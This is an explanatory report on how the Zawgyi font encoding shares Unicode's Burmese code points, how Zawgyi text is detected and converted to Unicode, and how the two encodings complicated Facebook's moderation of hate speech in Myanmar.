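| Vietnamese "peace" | hòa: U+0068 U+00F2 U+0061 | hoà: U+0068 U+006F U+00E0 |
| "Hindi" in Hindi | हिंदी: U+0939 U+093F U+0902 U+0926 U+0940 | हिन्दी: U+0939 U+093F U+0928 U+094D U+0926 U+0940 |
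| Malayalam "cockroach" | പാറ്റ: U+0D2A U+0D3E U+0D31 U+0D4D U+0D31 | പാററ: U+0D2A U+0D3E U+0D31 U+0D31 |

The Vietnamese spellings put the tone mark on different vowels. The Hindi spellings write the *n* sound either as a dot above the line or as a consonant joined to the next consonant. According to the Unicode Consortium, the side-by-side spelling in Malayalam was usual until around 1960, when the stacked spelling began to replace it.

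The same word can vary in both spelling and encoding. The Vietnamese spellings hoà and hòa can each be composed or decomposed. NFC merges the composed and decomposed forms of hoà but never turns hoà into hòa. A moderator who knows Vietnamese can add both spellings to a list of forbidden words, but cannot tell from the screen that a post contains hoà in decomposed form.

Some language-processing tools merge spelling variants as well as encoding variants, which can help a search engine find more results. If such a tool improves a model's performance, either kind of merging may be responsible, or both. Merging spellings can also introduce errors. Malayalam ററ represents *ṯṯa* in the word for cockroach but *ṟaṟa* in ടെംപററി ("temporary"), so a program that stacked the letters everywhere would correct the first word and misspell the second.

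The boundary is less clear when a difference shows only in some words or fonts. In Persian text, an Arabic yeh looks the same as a Persian yeh in ریال but different in علی, even though the same keyboard produced both. The two forms of आ look alike in one font and different in another. These are still encoding variants, because the writer meant the same letter each time and did not choose between two spellings.

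## How Zawgyi stores Burmese in Unicode's own code points

Unlike the variants described so far, Zawgyi changes the meanings that Unicode gives to code points. It uses the same 160 code points as Unicode's main Burmese block, U+1000 to U+109F, but its font draws different signs for many of them. A program that applies Unicode's rules to Zawgyi text therefore reads the wrong characters, often in an impossible order.

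### Why Zawgyi spread

Unicode has included Burmese since version 3.0, released in September 1999, but for years few computers could display it. Burmese signs change shape and position depending on the letters around them, so a computer needs software that picks the right shape for each context. Hotchkiss's *Battle of the fonts*, in the magazine Frontier Myanmar, reports that Windows could not do this for Burmese until Service Pack 2 of Windows XP, and that a font using the new software followed in 2005. Installing the font still took some technical knowledge. According to Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate from Zawgyi* (2019), people also built their own solutions because military rule and international sanctions had isolated Myanmar.

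Ngwe Tun's early font Myazedi gave every shape of a sign its own code point, so the writer picked the shape and the computer only had to draw it. A user licence cost $100 and a developer licence $1,000, which few companies in Myanmar could afford. Zawgyi-One, released in Mandalay in 2006, was free. It closely resembled Myazedi, and its first version still contained some of Ngwe Tun's copyright messages. His company threatened to sue, and Zawgyi's developers changed the font to make copying harder to prove, which took it further from Unicode.

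Demand for Burmese text online grew quickly after the protests of 2007 and Cyclone Nargis in 2008. A popular news portal used Zawgyi and linked to the download, and a well-known blogger wrote instructions for setting up blogs with it. Some later releases made Zawgyi the default for the whole computer, for example by inserting it into Microsoft's Arial font. Huawei and Samsung then sold phones with built-in Zawgyi support. Most phones don't let their owners change the font, as the Unicode Consortium notes, so people who bought these phones usually began writing Zawgyi without knowing it.

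Unicode's treatment of Burmese was still changing during these years. Before version 5.1, *asat* had no code point of its own, so software stored it as U+1039 followed by the invisible zero width non-joiner. Software stored the medial *r* as U+1039 followed by the ordinary letter *ra*. ThanLwinSoft's *A Guide to Using Myanmar Unicode*, written by a developer of Burmese software, reports that programs often stripped the non-joiner, which erased the difference between *asat* and a stacked consonant.

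In ISO/IEC's *Proposal to encode seven additional Myanmar characters in the UCS* (2006), national standards bodies and several organizations from Myanmar asked for separate characters instead. (The UCS is the international standard that runs parallel to Unicode.) They considered the cost of the change effectively nil because software that followed Unicode inside Myanmar was still experimental. They consulted Ngwe Tun, among others. Unicode made the change in version 5.1 (2008).

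By then, Zawgyi had been available for about two years. The chart in the 2006 proposal leaves U+105A to U+109F empty, and U+103A to U+103F had no meaning until Unicode adopted the proposal. Zawgyi used both ranges for Burmese shapes. Unicode later assigned other characters to them, so the same code points came to have two meanings.

### The word for Myanmar, sign by sign

မြန်မာ is encoded as U+1019 U+103C U+1014 U+103A U+1019 U+102C in standard Unicode and as U+103B U+1019 U+1014 U+1039 U+1019 U+102C in Zawgyi. The table gives the meaning of each code point in both schemes. The Unicode Consortium's *Zawgyi_my.txt*, a file of rules for converting Zawgyi to Unicode, shows the Zawgyi meanings.

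| Code point | Standard Unicode | Zawgyi | Form in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+1019 | letter *ma* | letter *ma* | both |
| U+1014 | letter *na* | letter *na* | both |
| U+102C | vowel sign *ā* | vowel sign *ā* | both |
| U+1039 | virama, an invisible sign that puts the next consonant below the previous one | *asat* | Zawgyi |
| U+103A | *asat* | medial *y* | Unicode |
| U+103B | medial *y* | medial *r* | Zawgyi |
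| U+103C | medial *r* | medial *w* | Unicode |

Zawgyi and Unicode use the same code points for the letters, but from U+1039 to U+103D, each Zawgyi code point stands for the sign that Unicode places one code point higher. For example, medial *w* is U+103C in Zawgyi and U+103D in Unicode, and medial *h* is U+103D in Zawgyi and U+103E in Unicode.

This shift garbles text when the font doesn't match the encoding. A Zawgyi phone displays the standard Unicode form of the word as မွနျမာ, roughly *mwa-nya-ma*, because its font draws U+103C as a medial *w* and U+103A as a medial *y*. The result is made up of ordinary Burmese signs but doesn't spell the word.

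On a Unicode phone, the Zawgyi form appears as ◌ျမန္မာ. It begins with U+103B, which Unicode treats as a medial *y*. There is no letter before it to attach to, so the software usually inserts a dotted circle. Later in the word, U+1039 shrinks the second *ma* and moves it below the *na*. Burmese has no spaces between words, so in running text U+103B may instead attach to the last letter of the previous word, which damages both words and leaves no dotted circle between them.

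### One sign, eight code points

A font for standard Unicode Burmese chooses the shape of each sign when it draws the text, whereas Zawgyi stores the shape in the text itself. The medial *r* is a line around its letter, so it has to be wider for some letters and cut short where it would touch another sign. Unicode has one code point for all these forms, U+103C, while Zawgyi has eight, U+103B and U+107E to U+1084.

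Other characters also have several numbers in Zawgyi. The Google search addresses in the talk by Carr and colleagues contain the country's full name, မြန်မာနိုင်ငံ, in both schemes:

- standard Unicode: U+1019 U+103C U+1014 U+103A U+1019 U+102C U+1014 U+102D U+102F U+1004 U+103A U+1004 U+1036;
- Zawgyi: U+103B U+1019 U+1014 U+1039 U+1019 U+102C U+108F U+102D U+102F U+1004 U+1039 U+1004 U+1036.

The letter *na* occurs twice in the name. Unicode stores both as U+1014, but Zawgyi stores the second as U+108F, a *na* with a shorter tail that leaves room for the vowel sign below it. Zawgyi also has three code points for the dot below, two for the vowel sign *u*, and a separate one for nearly every consonant that can be written small beneath another.

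These extra shapes mean that one Zawgyi word can have several stored forms. Hotchkiss gives the example of မြို့ (*myo*, "town"), which can be written in six ways in Zawgyi that all look correct, and in many more that look odd but remain readable. The conversion rules turn all three of the Zawgyi sequences below into the Unicode one:

| Scheme | Sequence for မြို့ |
|---|---|
| Standard Unicode | U+1019 U+103C U+102D U+102F U+1037 |
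| Zawgyi | U+107F U+1019 U+102D U+1033 U+1095 |
| Zawgyi, with another dot | U+107F U+1019 U+102D U+1033 U+1094 |
| Zawgyi, with the vowel signs swapped | U+107F U+1019 U+1033 U+102D U+1095 |

The last row differs only in the order of code points. Zawgyi has no prescribed order for signs, and its font draws each one at a fixed place near the letter, so swapping two signs often makes no visible difference. Signs that appear to the left of a letter are usually stored before it. The word နေ ("sun") is U+1014 U+1031 in Unicode, with the vowel after the consonant, but normally U+1031 U+1014 in Zawgyi, which matches the order on the screen.

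A filter that works directly on Zawgyi therefore faces encoding variants within the scheme as well.

### Code points that Shan, Mon and Karen need

According to Carr and colleagues, Zawgyi needs all 160 code points of the Myanmar block for Burmese alone, while Unicode needs about 80. Unicode uses much of the rest for other languages of Myanmar that share the script, including Shan, Karen and Mon. Carr and colleagues count about 3.2 million speakers of Shan, 2.6 million of Karen and 750,000 of Mon.

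| Code point | Standard Unicode | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| U+105A | Mon letter *nga* | tall *ā* sign with *asat* |
| U+1060 | Mon medial *l* | small *ka* below a letter |
| U+1062 | vowel sign in S'gaw Karen and Shan | small *ga* below a letter |
| U+1075 | Shan letter *ka* | small *da* below a letter |
| U+1086 | Shan vowel sign | the Burmese letter *great sa* |
| U+1088 | Shan tone sign | medial *h* with the vowel sign *u* |

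The word တႆး (*tai*), the Shan people's name for themselves, is U+1010 U+1086 U+1038 in Unicode. A Zawgyi phone displays the middle character as a Burmese letter, so the word looks like တဿး. Zawgyi has no code point for that vowel sign, so no other sequence can produce the word. A Shan speaker can't write the language correctly on such a phone, and a Shan post written elsewhere is unreadable on it.

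### Why range checks and normalization can't separate the two

Programs often guess the language of a text from the range its code points fall in. This method can tell Burmese from Thai or Hindi, but it can't tell Zawgyi from standard Unicode Burmese because both use the same range. For example, all six code points in the Zawgyi form of မြန်မာ also occur elsewhere in correct Unicode Burmese.

Standard Burmese rarely needs code points from U+1060 upwards, so a narrower check could treat them as a sign of Zawgyi. This check would miss the Zawgyi form of မြန်မာ and wrongly flag nearly all Shan text. Those code points were a better clue before Unicode 5.1 because Unicode had not yet assigned them.

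Normalization doesn't help either. All four forms leave the Zawgyi sequence for မြန်မာ unchanged, since it contains nothing to split, sort or join.

NFC can still alter other Zawgyi text slightly. The rule that puts the dot below (U+1037) before *asat* also applies to U+1039, as Hosken notes. U+1039 is *asat* in Zawgyi, so a Zawgyi syllable ending in U+1039 U+1037 becomes U+1037 U+1039. The two versions probably look alike in a Zawgyi font, and merging them removes one of Zawgyi's internal variants. But NFC doesn't reorder a dot typed as U+1094 or U+1095, because Unicode defines those code points as Shan digits. NFC also joins U+1025 and U+102E into U+1026, as it does in standard text.

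Checking whether text is in NFC doesn't show whether it is Zawgyi or standard Burmese, because Zawgyi text can pass the check and newly typed standard Burmese can fail it due to the order of *asat* and the dot.

### Detecting Zawgyi with a statistical model

A program can instead use the order of the code points as evidence. In Unicode, a word can't begin with U+103B, but many Zawgyi words do. Google's *Myanmar Tools* (2017), a free software library, uses such evidence to estimate the probability that a string is Zawgyi. Its model is a Markov chain, which looks only at which code point follows which.

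The model contains two sets of probabilities, one learned from Unicode text and one from Zawgyi. Both come from several megabytes of text collected from websites. Given a new string, the detector does the following:

1. It takes each pair of neighbouring code points, and also counts the step from the start of the string to the first code point and from the last one to the end.
2. For each step, it subtracts the logarithm of the step's probability in Zawgyi from the logarithm of its probability in Unicode. The result is positive if the step is more typical of Unicode and negative if it is more typical of Zawgyi.
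3. It adds these numbers to get a score, *S*.
4. It calculates the probability of Zawgyi as 1 / (1 + e^*S*).

A score of zero gives a Zawgyi probability of 0.5. In examples from Carr and colleagues, a string with a score of −24.0 has a probability of 1.0000, and one with a score of +10.7 has a probability of 0.0000. Google's engineers also evaluated a neural network and a model based on the frequency of pairs, but chose the Markov chain. Facebook used the same approach for its own detector but trained it on Facebook content.

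A short string can be enough to identify Zawgyi if it contains a decisive character sequence. Google's *Tools for processing font encodings used in Myanmar*, the library's Python documentation, gives the example U+1019 U+1039 U+1038, which scores 0.999772, or odds of more than 4,000 to one in favour of Zawgyi. In Zawgyi, the string is a letter with *asat* and a tone mark, a common way to end a syllable. In Unicode, U+1039 should be followed by a consonant to stack, but here it is followed by the tone mark.

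### Where the detector is uncertain

Many short strings contain no such step. In mid-2017, the detector rated 78.7 percent of Burmese Google searches as strongly Zawgyi, 0.9 percent as strongly Unicode, and the remaining 20.5 percent as uncertain. Longer posts should be easier to classify than searches, which are only a few words long, but comments and chat messages can be just as short.

Some strings are identical in both schemes, including the word စာ ("letter", U+1005 U+102C) and many strings made up mostly of consonants. The detector may return any value for these, which does no harm because converting them changes nothing. A program can recognize them by running the converter and comparing the result with the original.

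Other strings are valid in both schemes but represent different text in each. U+1019 U+103C is မြ (*mya*, "emerald") in Unicode and မွ (*mwa*) in Zawgyi. If somebody sends only those two code points, the recipient can't tell from the message which syllable the writer saw. Carr and colleagues found that the converter left most of their ambiguous searches unchanged. For the rest, which they put at 3 percent, they proposed searching for both the original and the converted text.

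Google recommends different thresholds for different uses. A threshold of 0.05 misses fewer than 1 percent of Zawgyi strings, which suits a system where a person checks the results. A threshold of 0.95 wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of Unicode strings, which suits automatic conversion. These figures apply to strings like those Google tested, and Google advises developers to tune the threshold on labelled samples of their own data.

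The formula assumes that Zawgyi and Unicode are equally likely in advance, so the right threshold depends on the mix of incoming text. If nine out of ten strings on a platform are Unicode, the odds start at nine to one against Zawgyi. A detector value of 0.9 represents odds of nine to one in favour, so the two cancel out and the string is equally likely to be either. As a country moves from Zawgyi to Unicode, a threshold that once worked well will therefore flag more Unicode text by mistake for each Zawgyi string it finds.

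The probability also rests on the assumption that the string is either Zawgyi or Unicode. The Unicode Consortium lists Myazedi among the other font encodings in common use, and a Myazedi text would still get a probability between 0 and 1. A post that contains the same message in both Zawgyi and Unicode gets a single probability unless the software splits it first.

In principle, a phone could report which encoding it uses, so software wouldn't have to guess. Carr and colleagues described this reporting as a mess in 2018, because manufacturers used different fonts and different codes to identify Zawgyi.

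### Why hand-written rules misflag Shan and Mon

Before it had a statistical detector, Google Search used regular expressions, which are hand-written text patterns, to detect Zawgyi. Carr and colleagues say these had poor accuracy. The patterns treated Burmese-script text outside the range used for Burmese as Zawgyi, so Google's software converted and garbled Shan and Mon pages that were already in correct Unicode.

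U+1075 is common in Zawgyi and absent from standard Burmese, but it is also an ordinary letter in Shan. A programmer who compares only Zawgyi and standard Burmese may therefore write a rule that mistakes Shan text for Zawgyi. Avoiding this error would require a way to recognize Shan, and similar exceptions would be necessary for Mon, the Karen languages and others.

Google's model avoids this problem through its training data. The instructions for retraining it call for text in six categories: Burmese in Unicode, Burmese in Zawgyi, Shan, Mon, Karen, and Pali in Burmese script. The last four give the model examples of Unicode text in which the higher code points are normal. In Shan, for instance, U+1075 often comes before U+103A (*asat*), a combination with no obvious use in Zawgyi, where it would be a small *da* followed by a medial *y*. The protection depends on these examples, and Google's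 list of training data covers only a few of the roughly 30 languages besides Burmese that use the script.

### Converting in two stages

Once a program decides that a text is Zawgyi, it can convert the text using the rules in *Zawgyi_my.txt*, which are part of ICU, a widely used library for handling international text. *Myanmar Tools* uses the same rules. In two main stages, the conversion replaces each Zawgyi code point with its Unicode counterpart and then puts the results in Unicode's order.

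The table shows မြန်မာ and သင်္ဘော ("ship") at both stages. The second word contains a *kinzi*, a small mark written above a letter to represent the *nga* that ends the previous syllable. Zawgyi encodes it as one code point, U+1064, while Unicode uses the three-code-point sequence U+1004 U+103A U+1039.

| Stage | မြန်မာ | သင်္ဘော |
|---|---|---|
| Zawgyi text | U+103B U+1019 U+1014 U+1039 U+1019 U+102C | U+101E U+1031 U+1018 U+1064 U+102C |
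| After mapping | U+103C U+1019 U+1014 U+103A U+1019 U+102C | U+101E U+1031 U+1004 U+103A U+1039 U+1018 U+102C |
| After reordering | U+1019 U+103C U+1014 U+103A U+1019 U+102C | U+101E U+1004 U+103A U+1039 U+1018 U+1031 U+102C |

For မြန်မာ, mapping changes U+103B to U+103C and U+1039 to U+103A. Reordering then moves the medial *r* after the letter it surrounds, which gives the sequence that a Unicode phone stores. In သင်္ဘော, the mapping rule for the *kinzi* puts its three code points before the letter *bha* (U+1018), and reordering then moves the vowel sign U+1031 after that letter.

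The mapping has to happen in a single pass. If the program applied the rules one after another to the whole text, it would turn U+103B into U+103C, then U+103D, and finally U+103E, because each of those numbers is also a Zawgyi code point with its own replacement.

Some rules depend on context. Zawgyi writers sometimes type the digit zero (U+1040) for the letter *wa*, which looks the same, so the converter changes it to the letter in certain positions, such as between a vowel sign and a non-digit character. Other rules remove spaces before attached signs and delete the second copy of a sign typed twice in a row, which the writer never sees because it lies on top of the first. Because the converter discards these duplicates and merges eight forms of the medial *r*, nobody can recover the exact Zawgyi sequence from the converted text.

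The converter puts the dot-below mark before *asat*, as NFC does, so a converted post can differ from a typed one until both are normalized.

Unlike normalization, conversion is not safe to repeat. If the converter receives မြန်မာ in standard Unicode, it treats U+103C as Zawgyi's medial *w* and U+103A as Zawgyi's medial *y*, and stores U+1019 U+103D U+1014 U+103B U+1019 U+102C, or မွနျမာ. A Zawgyi phone displays the same wrong word for the original Unicode text, but after the conversion the error is in the stored text and appears on every phone.

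## Content moderation in Myanmar under two encodings

In 2018, Myanmar had about as many Facebook users as internet users, and most of them wrote Burmese in Zawgyi. Facebook's reporting tools, human reviewers and hate speech classifiers therefore had to handle Burmese in both Zawgyi and Unicode, at a time when some users were inciting violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Facebook has acknowledged that the split made moderation harder, but it does not appear to have published any measurement of the effect. Its moderation failures in Myanmar also had causes unrelated to encoding.

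### What Facebook acknowledged in 2018

Myanmar came online within a few years. In 2009, fewer than 1 percent of its people had a smartphone or home internet, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). By January 2018, Facebook had about 20 million users there, and most phones on sale came with the app preinstalled. Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit with expertise in human rights, to write the assessment but left BSR in control of the content. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice and consulted around 60 people.

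Local organizations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. In 2017, Myanmar's military committed atrocities against the Rohingya, and in August 2018 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that serious crimes under international law had occurred and warranted investigation and prosecution. According to BSR, the mission also described how people had used Facebook to spread hostility towards Muslims, the Rohingya and activists. BSR adds that nobody fully understands how posts on Facebook relate to violence offline.

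Facebook published its own account, *Update on Myanmar*, the same month. In it, Su, a product manager, wrote that the company had been "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate". Su reported that people rarely flagged harmful posts in Burmese, and attributed this to problems with the reporting tools, technical issues with font display, and unfamiliarity with Facebook's rules. Su wrote that over 90 percent of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, but did not estimate how much of the low reporting was due to the fonts.

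### Reports, reviewers and classifiers

Facebook depended on users to report posts, reviewers to judge them, and software to find posts that nobody reported. The use of two encodings made all three tasks harder.

To report content, users had to understand Facebook's reporting tools, but people with Zawgyi phones could not properly read Help Center instructions written in Unicode, as Su acknowledged. Facebook offered a Zawgyi version of its interface, but in 2018 it withdrew this option for new users so that everyone would eventually see the same buttons, instructions and reporting tools. In the short term, this helped only people whose phones could display Unicode. A new user with a Zawgyi phone who chose Burmese would have seen a garbled interface unless the app converted the text, and Facebook did not announce working converters for both Facebook and Messenger until September 2019.

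The mismatch also kept people with Unicode phones from recognizing threats in their neighbours' Zawgyi posts, which appeared as garbled text. In Frontier Myanmar's September 2019 article *Zawgyi to Unicode*, an unnamed Facebook spokesperson said that Myanmar had some of the lowest rates of user reports for hate speech in the world.

Reviewers needed the right font to judge a report. Facebook's engineers said one advantage of Unicode was that reviewers could work "without needing to know how the content was encoded", which suggests that they had needed to know before. In the wrong font, a plain threat would look like a jumble of signs, and a hurried reviewer might have dismissed it. Facebook has not said how often this happened.

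Short comments would have been the hardest cases because they can be readable in both encodings. People BSR interviewed asked for reviewers to see whole comment threads instead of single comments, so that reviewers could judge a remark in context. The surrounding text would also have helped reviewers notice that a comment was in the other encoding.

Classifiers had to learn from examples in two encodings, and examples in one helped them little with text in the other. Facebook's engineers also said that variation within Zawgyi made classifiers hard to train.

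Zawgyi was the majority encoding in Myanmar, whereas the third link of the argument concerns a weaker variant that is rare. Zawgyi caused trouble because it was irregular and because the available examples were split between two encodings. It would fit the argument better today if most people have since switched to Unicode, because new training data would contain little of it.

A single encoding would not have solved every problem with the classifiers. Some of BSR's interviewees doubted that machines could handle Burmese at all, because so little Burmese text with English translations existed for training. One also cited what they called the language's lack of sentence structure.

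### Facebook's conversion pipeline

Around September 2018, Facebook began converting Burmese text to Unicode before its classifiers processed it. The date comes from Facebook's engineering post of 26 September 2019, which places the change "about a year ago". The engineers detected and converted the text with Google's *Myanmar Tools* library, which they called a major improvement in accuracy over their previous library of hand-written patterns. They did not specify whether the previous library had also converted text for the classifiers.

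In September 2019, Facebook added conversion for readers, so that people could read each other's posts whichever phone they had. The process has three steps:

1. The software estimates whether the author typed the text in Zawgyi or Unicode. Its detector learned from public Facebook posts, which are shorter and less formal than web pages and contain more slang and typing errors.
2. The app finds out which encoding the reader's phone displays.
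3. If the two differ, the server converts the text to the phone's encoding before sending it.

In the second step, the app measures the width of a test string on the phone. The post does not give the string, but U+1000 U+1039 U+1000 would work. A Unicode font stacks the two letters, so the result is one letter wide. A Zawgyi font places them side by side, which makes the result about twice as wide. The app can therefore identify the encoding without knowing the font's name.

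The app then includes the answer in the language code it sends with later requests. In the engineers' example, my_Qaag_MM, "my" stands for Burmese, "Qaag" for Zawgyi and "MM" for Myanmar.

| Author typed in | Reader's phone uses | Text sent to the reader | Text sent to the classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode | Unicode | unchanged | unchanged |
| Unicode | Zawgyi | converted to Zawgyi | unchanged |
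| Zawgyi | Unicode | converted to Unicode | converted to Unicode |
| Zawgyi | Zawgyi | unchanged | converted to Unicode |

The classifiers should receive Unicode in every row.

### Gaps in the pipeline

Facebook's engineers acknowledged several limits of their system. People had typed Zawgyi into status updates, comments, user names, video subtitles and private messages, which don't all pass through a single pipeline. Detecting and converting the encoding every time someone loads content would take too much time and computing power. The server also can't run the width test before it pushes a notification to a phone. Messages and comments are often very short, which makes the detector less accurate.

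The engineers were describing problems with displaying text, and not all of them affect moderation. Pushed notifications aren't a problem for a classifier, because its input doesn't depend on the reader's phone. Short comments are a problem, because the software has to guess the author's encoding whether it is displaying the text or classifying it. If it mistakes a Zawgyi insult for Unicode, the classifier receives unconverted Zawgyi, and if it mistakes a Unicode insult for Zawgyi, the converter garbles correct text.

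The lack of a single pipeline probably matters too. A classifier for video subtitles, for instance, would receive converted text only if somebody had added conversion at that point. The engineers wrote that they converted "all content" before it reached the classifiers, but they also found it difficult to capture Zawgyi everywhere people could enter it. They did not list the kinds of text that the moderation step covered or give the detector's error rate on Facebook posts.

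Many publishers in Myanmar put the same message in both encodings in a single post. The detector assigns one encoding to the whole post, but the classifier should still receive one good copy. If the software treats the post as Zawgyi, it converts the Zawgyi half correctly and garbles the Unicode half. If it treats the post as Unicode, it keeps the Unicode half intact and leaves the Zawgyi half unconverted. The unreadable half might still confuse the classifier, and if the two halves contained different messages, one of them would be lost.

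Converting posts for display may also have made reposted copies of removed content harder to catch. BSR found that most people in Myanmar shared posts by copying and pasting the text instead of using the share button, and some interviewees wanted software to catch copies of content that Facebook had already removed. An exact copy is easy to catch because its code points match the original. But once Facebook began converting posts for display, someone with a Zawgyi phone who copied a Unicode post would paste a Zawgyi version of it. Software that looked for copies would then have to convert the texts to the same encoding before comparing them.

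### The national switch and the reported end of conversion

Unicode was due to become the default encoding for Burmese throughout Myanmar on 1 October 2019. According to Frontier Myanmar, the Myanmar Computer Federation, an industry body, concentrated on telecom operators, content providers, device makers, service centres and the technology community, expecting ordinary users to follow them. Three of the four mobile operators named in the article promised to use only Unicode from that day. The Ministry of Information sent media companies a Zawgyi-encoded email telling them to publish in Unicode on their websites and social media.

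About 90 percent of users still had Zawgyi shortly before the switch, roughly the same share as Su had given a year earlier. Many would have to update their apps or take their phones to a service centre. An IT specialist at a community technology hub expected many people, but not everyone, to change within three months. Ye Myat Thu, one of Zawgyi's developers, thought that users might stay with what they could read. These forecasts don't show how quickly people actually switched.

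Facebook's spokesperson told Frontier Myanmar that the company would keep its conversion tools until most people in the country used Unicode. Saw Aung Myin (2025) reported in a July update to an online petition that Facebook and Messenger had stopped converting automatically between the two encodings, following an announcement in June. The update does not identify who made the announcement, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, does not appear to have confirmed the change on its news or engineering pages.

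If the report is correct, anyone who still has a Zawgyi phone again sees Unicode posts as garbled text. Old Zawgyi posts would appear garbled to everyone else unless Facebook has converted its stored copies. Ye Myat Thu asked in 2019 what companies like Facebook and Google would do with their old Zawgyi data, and the petition update does not answer that question.

The update concerns only the text that readers see. Facebook began converting text before it reached the classifiers about a year earlier, as a separate step, so the company could end the conversion for readers and keep the one for moderation. Meta does not appear to have described the moderation step publicly since 2019, and whether it still exists is unclear. Outsiders could look for signs of it by comparing how Facebook treats the same post in each encoding, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

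### How much of the failure the encoding explains

Facebook measured its progress in Myanmar by the share of removed hate speech that it found before any user reported it. The latest figure comes from *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), the company's response to BSR.

| Period | Share that Facebook found itself | Changes during or shortly before the period |
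|---|---|---|
| October to December 2017 | 13% | none described |
| April to June 2018 | 52% | a dedicated Myanmar team; over 60 Burmese-language reviewers by June |
| July to September 2018 | 63% | new rule on misinformation in July; bans on military leaders in August; conversion before the classifiers around September |

The share rose by 50 percentage points, 39 of them before July 2018. Conversion with the better library began around September, so it can't explain those 39 points. It could have contributed to the last 11, but probably not much, since it arrived near the end of the quarter. Zawgyi may still have done harm, because better software and more reviewers may have raised the share despite the encoding problem, and the older library may already have been converting some text.

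The measure also leaves out hate speech that Facebook never removed. In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of content, of which it had found about 40,000, or 63 percent, itself. That percentage would be the same whether the 64,000 pieces were nearly all the hate speech on the platform or a tenth of it.

A broken reporting tool can increase Facebook's own share of removals. If users' reports had led to 12,000 removals instead of about 24,000, with everything else the same, that share would have risen to 77 percent. Fonts that kept people from reporting posts would therefore have made Facebook's software look more effective. Neither Su nor Warofka gives the number of removals for the earlier quarters or breaks down any figure by encoding.

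Over the same period, Facebook also added reviewers. By November 2018, it had hired 99 native speakers of Myanmar's languages to review content, up from just over 60 in June. Su credited the rise in detection to investment in both technology and people, and the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects. Reviewers' decisions can also provide training examples, so hiring more reviewers may have improved the software.

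Facebook's rules caused some of the failure. BSR explains that before July 2018, Facebook usually made misinformation less prominent instead of removing it. A false rumour about the Rohingya could therefore stay up even if every reviewer and classifier had interpreted it correctly. That July, Facebook began deleting misinformation that could contribute to violence.

Encoding also doesn't explain how the military was able to use the platform. In August 2018, Facebook removed 52 pages and 18 accounts and banned 20 individuals and organizations, including the head of the armed forces, Min Aung Hlaing. Some of the pages had posed as independent sources of news and opinion while promoting the military's messages. Exposing them required finding out who ran them, which software can't do by converting text.

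According to Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), UN investigators reviewed 43 Facebook pages and 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017. They concluded that coordinated hate campaigns were part of a wider strategy to dehumanize the Rohingya and encourage hostility towards them.

Several of BSR's interviewees thought Facebook lacked the will to act. One complained that the company had taken real action only after four years of appeals, when a letter from local organizations attracted attention. Another thought Facebook cared more about its reputation in Washington than about solutions in Myanmar. These are the opinions of anonymous critics, but BSR itself advised Facebook to recognize how long people had been raising concerns.

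It is also hard to separate the effects of the encoding from those of Facebook's priorities. Google's free library dates from 2017, but Facebook's classifiers did not benefit from it until about September 2018. Facebook could have reduced the problem earlier, so some of the damage that Zawgyi did in those months may be due to the company's delay.

Support for the switch to Unicode is one of 29 main recommendations in BSR's assessment. BSR placed it under changes to the wider system, not under the enforcement of Facebook's rules, although it expected the switch to make reporting easier and to help efforts against hate speech. (BSR also writes that Facebook had disabled Unicode for new users, but it was Zawgyi that Facebook disabled.)

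BSR's judgement has limits. BSR did not audit Facebook's processes, and it described Facebook as linked to the hate speech on its platform without having caused or contributed to it. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on an international law blog, argued that the assessment "neatly sidesteps difficult questions" that the UN mission had raised.

Most statements about how Zawgyi hindered moderation come from Facebook, which had an interest in attributing its failures to a technical problem that every other company in the country shared. The explanation is still credible because the code points show why each problem would arise. The case is strongest for user reporting, since over 90 percent of phones could not properly display instructions written in Unicode. Harm to the classifiers is plausible but unmeasured. Encoding does not explain the weak rule on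 misinformation, the hidden military pages or the years of unanswered warnings, which probably contributed more to the overall failure.

### Hate speech on Facebook after the switch

Moderation errors continued after Myanmar officially moved to Unicode. In April 2021, a user posted in Burmese about ways to limit funding for the military, which had seized power that February. Facebook removed the post as hate speech, but the Oversight Board, which reviews some of its moderation decisions, overturned the removal. The Board recommended that Facebook make its internal rules available in the languages its moderators review. Even with the correct font, a reviewer can misinterpret the rules and remove a legitimate post or leave a hateful one online.

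Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, carried out a broader test between August 2025 and July 2026. Its researchers collected 232 public Facebook posts that they judged serious enough for international law to permit or require restrictions. Over half targeted the Rohingya. The researchers watched each post for a month, used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar to report those still online, and appealed every rejection.

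| Stage | Newly deleted | Still online |
|---|---|---|
| One month of watching | 132 | 100 (43%) |
| After 100 reports | 3 | 97 (42%) |
| After appeals | 13 | 84 (36%) |

Facebook accepted 3 percent of the reports and rejected 89 percent. The other 8 percent never received a decision. Of the appeals, it accepted 15 percent. (One of the study's charts shows 140 posts deleted after the reporting stage, but the other figures imply 135.)

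The researchers could not determine why 132 posts disappeared in the first month, because Facebook shows the same notice whether its software removed a post, a reviewer acted on someone else's report, or the author deleted it. DVB's *Meta's moderation shift leaves Myanmar nationalities exposed to online hate* (2026), a news report on the study, nevertheless attributes all 132 to automated moderation.

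The study does not mention encoding, Zawgyi, Unicode or fonts, so it can't show whether Facebook treats Burmese text in the two encodings alike. Its sample may also contain few Zawgyi posts, because the researchers found posts partly through keyword searches, and a search typed in Unicode could miss Zawgyi text if Facebook's search tool doesn't convert it.

Encoding is nevertheless an unlikely explanation for most of the rejected reports. The researchers could read the posts and use the reporting tools, which many people could not do in 2018. Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after receiving them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. A reviewer struggling with a font would not produce such regular intervals. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may have rejected reports automatically when they reached a deadline, but it can't rule out other explanations,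 such as batch processing.

The posts were also difficult to classify. Three-quarters mocked people's identity or used slurs, and 61 percent accused whole groups of being criminals or security threats. A post could fall into several categories. Only 1 percent called for imminent physical harm, although the researchers had reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the sample. Converting text to Unicode gives a classifier the right letters, but the classifier still has to learn that a nickname is an insult or that a news story is false.

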